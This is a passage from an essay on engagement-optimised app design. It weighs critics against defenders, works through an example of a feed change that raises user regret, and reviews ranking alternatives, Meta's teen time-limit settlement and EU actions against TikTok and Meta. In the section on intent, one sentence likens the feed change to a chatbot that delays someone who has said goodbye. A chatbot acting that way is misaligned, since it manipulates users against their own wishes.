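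He starts from the premise that technology should help people pursue their own goals, such as learning the piano or spending more time with their family. The industry instead measures success by views, clicks and time on site. Nobody's goal is to spend as much time as possible on social media, so a product designed to raise those numbers will lead people away from what they want.

The last step doesn't quite follow. Restaurants pursue revenue, which diners don't care about, and still serve people the meals they came for. Much depends on how closely the company's metric tracks its customers' goals. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a reason to expect a poor match. Recommendation systems learn from behaviour, which is a bad guide to second-order desires, meaning people's wishes about which of their desires to act on. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker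 is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack, and a system that counts viewing has the same difficulty.

This problem could arise in a company of well-meaning people, because it comes from the data, not anyone's motives. But some behaviour does reveal second-order desires. People set time limits, mute accounts and delete apps, and a company could give those actions much more weight than another minute of viewing.

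In *The Monster and the Bank*, Williams (2018) says his case against engagement-optimised products needs neither addiction nor manipulation. He thinks most design involves hidden control of information, and that comparisons with drugs confuse clinical standards with moral ones. He refuses to weigh the products' benefits against their harms, because that would mean accepting technology that works against its users as long as it gives them something in return. He also sees no need to wait for randomised trials, and compares doing so to checking that an approaching army has bullets in its guns.

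The army comparison assumes that the products are hostile, which Williams needs to prove. People who give up social media in trials mostly feel only slightly better, which would be surprising if the products did little except work against them. But in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams worries that digital technology could slowly weaken people's ability to reflect and control themselves, and a six-week trial can't rule that out.

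### The case for engaging products

Nir Eyal, whose 2014 book *Hooked* teaches companies how to build habit-forming products, thinks much of the criticism is a moral panic. *What is tech addiction?* (Stoller, 2026) quotes his view that it would be "dumb" to make products less interesting, since people use them because they are interesting. On this view, the makers of all good products want people to use them.

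Eyal also argues that nobody can separate what makes a product fun from what makes it addictive. In *Is Some Tech Too Engaging?*, on his blog Nir and Far, he gives the example of Zoe Chance, a Yale professor who became hooked on a pedometer. Late one night, its app challenged her to walk up some stairs, then offered to triple her points if she climbed four more flights. By two in the morning she had climbed more than 2,000 steps and strained her neck. According to the manufacturer's chief executive, only 3 per cent of users walked as much each day as she did.

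The story partly undermines Eyal's point. A pedometer can make walking fun without offering someone triple points for more stairs late at night, just after they have finished a climb. Similarly, the people who turned off autoplay in the Netflix experiment still had access to every programme, and they watched for less time. Some of what makes a product hard to stop using is its quality, as with a gripping series. But a company can still ask whether a particular feature improves the time people spend on the product or only makes it harder to stop.

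Eyal next argues that most people aren't compulsive users. In Nir and Far's *Can We Regulate Social Networks To Curb Addiction*, he puts the share who are pathologically addicted at 3 to 10 per cent, and objects that banning features would make the products worse for everyone else. Satel (2026), in *Can You Really Be Addicted to Social Media*, is also sceptical, and mocks the habit of invoking dopamine to make anything sound addictive. This weakens the charge of exploitation, which relies on addiction, but it doesn't affect Williams's argument. A small percentage can also be a lot of people, since a feature that made 3 per cent of a billion users miserable would affect 30 million.

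Defenders of these products can also say that adults may spend their evenings as they like. If someone enjoys two hours of videos after work, a critic who calls the time wasted may simply have different tastes. But this doesn't settle what to do when a person's own choices conflict, as when someone sets a 30-minute limit in the morning and overrides it at night. The morning choice seems to deserve more respect because they made it with time to think, although it might also reflect guilt they picked up from the news. A company that appeals to free choice should at least make it as easy to turn a feature off as to leave it on.

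Finally, Eyal regards persuasion techniques as neutral tools. In Big Think's *Use the Regret Test to Promote Ethical Behavioral Design*, he says that they are fine for helping people to save money, exercise or learn a language. He has a point, since the same streak feature that annoys a teenager may help an adult learn Spanish, but someone has to decide whether a use is good. In Adobe's *The Morality of Manipulation* (2017), Eyal tells designers to ask whether their product materially improves people's lives and whether they use it themselves. A designer could sincerely answer yes to both and still be wrong about whether the product helps other people.

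Good intentions are common in this industry. STVP's *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2024), a talk at Stanford, recalls a class there in which students studied how technology could persuade people for good. One of them, Mike Krieger, later co-founded Instagram. STVP's *The Magic of Persuasive Design* (2024) also credits Snapchat's inventor with good intentions, but objects to streaks because they set one person against the many engineers and designers behind the feature. Even a neutral tool can be unfair when the company using it can draw on thousands of experiments and the user has only willpower to resist it.

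Eyal proposes a better test in *Ask a Behavioral Scientist*. Before launching a doubtful feature, a company should tell a representative sample of people everything the designer knows, then ask whether they would still use it and whether they would regret it. If they would regret it, he says, the company shouldn't build the feature. He also says that a company exploits people if it profits from users it can see are addicted and does nothing to help them. These are large concessions from someone who is often described as the industry's defender. He and his critics agree that it is wrong to keep people using a product against their wishes, and disagree mainly about how often this happens.

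### Two extra minutes

Suppose a team tests a change to a feed that 10 million people use every day. Average use rises by two minutes a day, and the share of people who say they regret that day's use rises from 20 to 21 per cent. The team releases the change to everyone, so about 100,000 more people a day regret their time on the feed. Whether this is deliberate harm depends on what the team wanted and knew.

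| State of mind | What it would mean here |
| --- | --- |
| Intending harm | The team wanted people to be worse off, or needed them to be for the change to work |
| Intending use while foreseeing harm | The team wanted the two minutes, saw the rise in regret and accepted it |
| Recklessness | The team suspected that regret might rise and released the change without checking |
| Negligence | The team never thought about regret, although a careful team would have |
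| Harm that nobody understood | An automated search found the change, and no reasonable check would have revealed the problem |

Companies have little reason to want users to feel regret, because it earns them nothing. The team would have been delighted to get the two minutes without it. On this reasoning, the regret is a side effect and the team didn't intend harm.

That excuses the team too easily if the two minutes come entirely from people who were trying to stop. The change then works by keeping people there against their wishes, as a chatbot does when it delays someone who has said goodbye. A team that understood this and went ahead intended to hold people back, even if it never wanted them to feel bad afterwards. "Deliberate harm" is a fair description if two lost minutes a day count as a harm. If the team had instead made the videos better, and some people had stayed up late to watch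 them, their regret would have been a side effect.

The team in the example had seen the survey result, so at least it intended the use and foresaw the harm. Regret was only a risk before the A/B test, but afterwards the team knew roughly how many people it would affect, even if it didn't know which ones. That makes it difficult to claim that the harm was unforeseen. Foreseen harm can be acceptable, as when a dentist knows that a filling will hurt. But the patient agrees to the pain and gets the benefit, whereas here the company gets the advertising income and hasn't asked the users. To justify the change, the team would need evidence that people who enjoyed the extra two minutes gained more than the others lost.

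If the team hadn't run the survey, the charge would be recklessness if it suspected a problem and negligence if it didn't. A court might not act on either. American negligence law focuses on physical injury and generally recognises purely emotional harm only in extreme cases, according to *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026). A hundred thousand people could regret how they spent their evening without any of them having an injury they could sue over.

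A product can cause harm that nobody understood. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a content moderation campaign meant to do some social good. The recommendation system learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and they used the platform more even after the campaign had ended, which nobody had intended. It would be harsh to blame a company for the first such surprise, but much fairer to blame it if it then failed to check for another.

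A company also can't pass all the responsibility to its software. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a designer can give a recommendation system an incentive to manipulate people, but that intention is harder to assign once a system makes its own decisions. The company is in a similar position to a sales manager who pays staff only by commission. The manager may not know that a salesman is misleading pensioners, but he chose a pay scheme that rewards it and ought to check how the salesman sells.

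Small harms can also build up without anyone seeing them. Suppose the team releases 50 changes in a year, and each raises the share of people with regrets by 0.1 percentage points, too little for its tests to detect. Together they add 5 points, or half a million people a day. Nobody foresaw harm from any single release, but a holdout could reveal the total. A company that suspects this buildup and decides not to keep a holdout is closer to being reckless than innocent.

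### Does it help to stop just short?

A company that keeps its product just below the point of aversion spares people the worst harm. The speaker in Every's *Are We Really Addicted?* says that most people have a "circuit breaker" that eventually prompts them to do something else, and that media companies don't want to burn out customers they hope to keep for life. Eyal similarly warns that companies that ignore regret will lose users. Nieman Lab's *Should you design for addiction or for loyalty?* (2018) tells publishers that addicts may quit completely once they discover that a product is bad for them.

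But the discomfort that makes people leave is also a warning, and a well-tuned product might never set it off. Suppose a harsh app takes three hours a week that someone regrets, and they delete it after ten weeks, having lost 30 hours. A milder app takes only one hour a week that they regret, so they never delete it, and by the end of a year they have lost 52 hours.

Chance's pedometer is a real example. Her husband had been telling her for some time that she had a problem, but she admitted it only after injuring her neck, and she later called the injury a blessing. If the app had stopped making offers after 500 steps, she probably wouldn't have been hurt, and she might have stayed hooked for much longer.

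A milder app isn't always worse for its users than a harsh one, because people who delete the harsh one also lose whatever they liked about it. It matters how the company avoids driving people away. If it removes something they dislike, as Facebook did when it sent fewer notifications, they have less reason to leave and are better off. But a slot machine that releases a small payout when a player seems about to stop only keeps the player from noticing the harm, so the player is no better off and has lost a warning.

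### Children and heavy users

The argument from free choice is much weaker for children, who are still developing the self-control it depends on. A low rate of regret is also less reassuring, because a 12-year-old may never have thought about how else to spend the evening. If the team in the example surveyed only adults, it knows very little about what the change does to children, and releasing it to them anyway is at least careless. But Williams warns against worrying only about children, and wants to protect "the most vulnerable parts of ourselves" as well as the most vulnerable people.

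Heavy users raise a different problem, because an average can hide them. An average increase of two minutes a day could mean two more minutes for everybody, or 100 more for one person in fifty and none for the rest. A small group can also account for much of a product's use. If 10 people in 100 spend five hours a day on an app and the other 90 spend 40 minutes, the 10 contribute 45 per cent of the total time. Such a company has a strong reason not to find out how many of these heavy users want to stop.

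Eyal points out that a social media company can't easily plead ignorance, because it knows how long each person spends on its product, whereas a brewer doesn't know which of its customers are alcoholics. He says he told leaders at Reddit, Snapchat and Facebook that they had an ethical obligation to help users who were struggling to cut down, and that they mostly ignored him. Long hours alone don't prove compulsion, since some heavy users work in social media or live far from their friends, but a company can easily ask them. Eyal argues in GamesBeat's *Tech companies, if you create addicts, you need to help them* that casinos and some game companies could hardly survive without their addicted customers, but that many other companies could afford to help.

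### If rivals won't hold back

A company might reply that it can't afford to be the only one to stop. If it gave up the two minutes, its users might spend them on a rival's app, and the company would lose money without helping anybody. Williams has some sympathy with this. He compares the industry to the bank in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, which evicts farmers even though every man who works there hates doing it. He concludes that "there is no one to blame" and that we can't expect companies to restrain themselves.

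Competition is a better excuse for some features than for others. People may well switch to an app with funnier videos, so a company that refuses to improve its own will lose them. They are less likely to switch to an app because it gets them to spend time they will regret. Competition can still push companies towards such features, since time spent on one app leaves less for the others, but giving up two minutes of use a day would rarely ruin a large company. YouTube kept its change to recommendations even after viewing time fell by half a per cent.

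Williams is also too generous in saying that nobody is to blame. Somebody read the survey result and approved the change, even if competition explains why a decent person might do so. A company that wants to hold back and fears only its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it blames competition while lobbying against such a rule, it is choosing to keep the pressure it complains about.

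## What could be tuned for instead, and what have regulators demanded?

Companies could tune their products for what people say was worth their time, and some already do so in part. Regulators have mostly focused on time limits, pauses and off switches, which leave the ranking of content much as it was. In November 2026, however, the European Commission said it wanted TikTok to base its recommendations on what people ask for instead of how long they watch.

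### Asking whether it was worth the time

A platform can ask viewers whether a video was worth watching. Goodrow, the engineer behind YouTube's billion-hours goal, explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the viewing time as "valued" only if they give four or five. Few viewers answer these surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict what everyone else would have answered.

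Suppose a clip about a celebrity feud would hold someone for 60 seconds but has only a 30 per cent chance of earning four stars, while a cooking lesson would hold them for 40 seconds and has an 80 per cent chance. Ranking by viewing time puts the feud first. If the system multiplies viewing time by the chance of that rating, the feud gets 18 valued seconds and the lesson gets 32, so the lesson comes first. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a survey can distinguish people who still want more from people who can't stop, while session length can't.

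Survey answers are scarce, though. If one view in 2,000 produces an answer, someone who watches 100 videos a day answers about once every three weeks. The model therefore predicts nearly all of that person's opinions from what they watched and liked, so some of the original bias can return. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, and some will praise a documentary because they feel they ought to like it.

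A survey about single videos can also miss regret about the whole evening. Someone may think each of 60 short videos was worth 30 seconds and still wish they had stopped after the tenth.

### Ranking by stated preference

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In early 2023 they collected the posts that the ranking chose for each participant and the newest posts from accounts the person followed. The political posts that the ranking chose were angrier and more hostile to the other side than those in the newest posts, and participants did not prefer them.

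The researchers then reordered the posts according to whether each participant said they wanted to see such posts. The new order contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. It may also have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to ask for fewer posts from their political opponents. Nobody used the reordered feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have spent less time on it or been happier with it.

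Zuckerberg described a similar gap at Facebook in a 2018 note, writing that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the site's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) quote this note in *Better Feeds* but reject his description of the pattern as natural, because people also learn what to post from a feed that rewards engagement.

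The most useful account of what companies have learned is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and others. It came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. They agreed that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, but concluded that surveys about individual items and measures of quality can raise it further. They reported that few people use platforms' feed controls, and that changes to ranking seldom measurably affect well-being in ordinary experiments. These conclusions draw partly on the participants' experience inside companies, which outsiders can't check.

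If the participants are right, a company that cares only about retention should still give surveys some weight. It would stop increasing that weight once retention stopped rising, even if a further increase would make its users better off. Voluntary changes are therefore likely to remove only the tuning that harms the company as well as its users.

### Experiments that last a year

Moehring and colleagues, a working group of 16 people from universities, industry and campaigning organisations, propose rules that would require platforms to publish the weights in their ranking scores and the measures they use to assess long-term value to users and to judge their product teams. Platforms would offer a choice of ranking systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value. They would also have to continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the results and let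 an independent auditor check them.

Publishing how a company judges its teams would help settle disputes about its aims, such as the one over Instagram's 46 minutes a day. X's releases show that publishing weights alone reveals less.

Holdouts are valuable mainly because small harms add up. In the earlier example, a company makes 50 changes in a year, and each raises the share of people who regret their use by 0.1 percentage points. If that share starts at 20 per cent, the company would need about 2.5 million survey answers from each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such change. A holdout that received none of the 50 changes would differ from other users by 5 percentage points, which about 1,100 answers from each group would be enough to detect.

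The people in a holdout also miss improvements. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok had withheld from about 10 per cent of its users a change intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the change would have helped him. But a holdout can be small (Facebook's holdout without adverts contains only 0.5 per cent of users), and a rule that requires long holdouts could exempt safety features.

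Companies may also find it hard to wait a year. A team that has to show results every quarter would probably have abandoned Facebook's test of fewer notifications before visits recovered.

A longer experiment doesn't help users if the company still measures the wrong thing. Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value, but a platform could name 12-month retention as its measure. A student who wishes TikTok didn't exist but keeps opening it would then count the same as one who is glad to use it. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask people in both experimental groups, including those who had left, whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

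### Meta's two-hour limit

Regulators have made more progress in imposing limits than in changing what companies measure. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day. The widely reported value of $17 billion is a maximum. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the documents and finds that about $12.2 billion is guaranteed, most of it spread over ten years, and another $5 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

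The main terms apply to teenagers in the states that signed:

| Term | When it applies | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily limit | After two hours across Instagram and Facebook | Total time, but not what fills it |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Late sessions |
| Muted notifications | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Prompts to return |
| Pauses | At 60 and 90 minutes, plus a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use | Missing stopping cues |
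| Hidden like counts | By default | Feedback on posts |
| Newest-first feed | If the teenager or a supervising parent chooses it | Ranking |

The pauses are due by late December 2026 and the daily limit by late February 2027, so there are no results yet. The limit should do more than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could dismiss. Once a teenager reaches the limit, Meta must block access until midnight, and the teenager can't raise the limit alone.

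The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", but a supervising parent can raise it, and neither messaging nor videos of at least 22 minutes count towards it. Someone who reaches the limit can therefore keep watching long videos, though Meta is not allowed to suggest this at that point. The exemptions make some sense, because talking to friends and watching a documentary are less like endless scrolling. But they also give Meta a reason to move teenagers towards long videos, which autoplay could play one after another unless the teenagers or their parents turn it off.

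The limit also depends on Meta knowing who is a teenager. By August 2027, Meta's age checks may wrongly class no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults if Meta uses a commercial method, or 14 per cent if it uses its own. The allowances for younger teenagers are 3 and 7 per cent respectively. Meta must treat a new account as a teenager's if it hasn't assessed the owner's age after 14 days.

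Even a limit that works may not reduce screen time much. In the 2020 election experiment, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. New Mexico's separate court order against Meta has the same weakness. Its ceiling of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day and would permit six hours a day for half the month.

The settlement partly addresses this by imposing stricter limits if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent ones. Meta would then have to stop teenagers after an hour on each app, while keeping the combined limit at two hours, and extend the night block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Someone who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, while someone who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. The greater benefit would come from limiting use of the rival apps that teenagers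 might switch to. Meta has published an open letter urging two of the three rivals to join, although it may have to pay the extra $5 billion if all three do. One would expect this from a company that fears losing users to competitors, whatever it thinks of the limits.

A cap on time could lead a platform to show more adverts. Suppose a teenager would spend 300 minutes a day on an app without adverts, and each extra advert per hundred posts shortens this by 10 minutes. Without a limit, the platform earns most by showing 15 adverts per hundred posts, and the teenager stays for 150 minutes. With a two-hour limit, it earns most by showing 18, because the extra adverts cut only time that the limit would have removed anyway. The teenager then wants to stop at exactly two hours. Falling advert prices might prevent this in practice, but a limit on time alone does not restrict how the platform uses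 that time.

The pauses and muted notifications are better aimed at compulsive use, because they change how a session continues or begins. The Netflix experiment suggests that even a short gap between episodes helps people stop, and showing Danish teenagers a prompt before an app opened reduced their use. People may learn to ignore a pause they see every day, so Meta must make the pauses progressively longer or more prominent and give an independent auditor data on how well they work. Muting alerts during lessons may do Meta little harm, judging by Facebook's year-long test.

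The newest-first feed would change the ranking itself, but only for those who choose it. Meta must offer it within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta must not preselect either answer. The teenagers who find it hardest to stop using the ranked feed may be the least likely to switch.

### Europe and infinite scroll

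The European Union is acting against similar features through the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them, but it does not ban any of these features outright. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed on both counts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and argues that a constant supply of new videos shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks,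 including at night, and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*).

On 10 July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Meta. It called for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default and for less "engagement-oriented" recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta rejected the accusations (Taha, *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic.

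The evidence behind the Commission's case varies in strength. Its complaint that people easily dismiss the time-management tools is well founded, since TikTok's own test showed that one of them had little effect. Its demand about autoplay also has experimental support, though from Netflix, where episodes are long. Its claim about brains on autopilot goes further than the research on dissociation supports.

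The Commission also criticised TikTok for ignoring how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. These are reasonable warning signs, because problematic Facebook users in Cheng and colleagues' survey made more of their visits late at night. A platform can easily monitor both, though neither proves compulsion.

### Asking TikTok not to rely on viewing time

The Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 examine the tuning in more depth than its earlier ones. They concern "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's "For You" feed keeps showing someone videos on the same subject, such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that officials told reporters they knew of no other regulator that had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

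Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because their concern was repetition. Hundreds of videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day could be bad for a teenager with an eating disorder, even if a single one may be harmless. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission faults TikTok for both assessing this risk poorly and doing too little about it, and that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

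Liu and colleagues' model of satiation suggests that a feed should switch topics before people tire of the current one. But a system that learns from viewing time can detect tiredness only when people watch less. Someone in low spirits may keep watching sad videos to the end, which gives the system no signal to stop showing them.

According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, refreshing it helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. In Shirali's music example, pressing such a button was worthwhile only if the listener looked at least 3.5 recommendations ahead. If the effect fades after two, a sensible listener won't press it, and the company may mistake their silence for satisfaction.

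The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would change what goes into the ranking score, so it could reduce unwanted use even if autoplay and infinite scroll stayed. Of the Commission's demands, this one has the least direct evidence behind it. Milli and colleagues' work on reordering posts supports it, but a feed of short videos has to choose hundreds of items a day for people who rarely express a preference. TikTok would still need to predict most of those preferences from behaviour, and a regulator would need to check whether TikTok was doing so honestly. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass.

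TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can still challenge the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, under which a platform could no longer base children's recommendations "solely" on signs of engagement. Because of the word "solely", a platform could add the predicted result of one survey to its ranking score, give it a tiny weight and argue that it had complied. X's score already includes the chance that someone will press "not interested", which is arguably an explicit preference. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that a committee of the European Parliament has called for a stricter rule that would ban engagement-based recommendations for minors.

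### Off switches and feed laws

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would also cover adults. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it would give people an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes for minors. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations, and the Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

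The Commission estimates that the proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time, and it also covers subscription traps and other practices that have little to do with feeds. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the plan but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. European Digital Rights campaigned for stronger protections.

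The Netflix experiment supports this objection, since most participants disliked having content continue automatically but had left autoplay on. An off switch helps people who know what they want and look for the setting. Having the feature off by default also protects people who never open the settings, and those who enjoy it can turn it back on in a few seconds. Autoplay is a good candidate for this because turning it off removes no programmes.

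Some American states have restricted how platforms rank posts for children. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states during 2023 and 2024, of which more than a dozen became law. In 2024, New York and California passed laws against giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The laws cover feeds that choose posts using information about the user, so a platform can still show children the newest posts from accounts they follow.

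Companies have fought such laws in court. PPC Land reports that Google and Meta sued over California's restrictions in November 2025, and that in August 2026 a federal judge ruling on a Californian law found that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. The Supreme Court had left a closely related question open in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and higher courts may disagree with the judge.

Removing personalised ranking would probably reduce the time children spend on these apps, as it did for adults in the 2020 test of newest-first feeds. It would also remove the predictions used to hide annoying posts. Moehring and colleagues add that newest-first feeds reward spam-like behaviour, because an account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as a friend who posts once. They would let platforms keep personalised ranking for minors if it is designed for long-term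 value, and require a non-personalised feed where a platform knows too little about what that value is. To keep choosing videos for a 13-year-old, a company would then need to know more than how long the child watched the last one.
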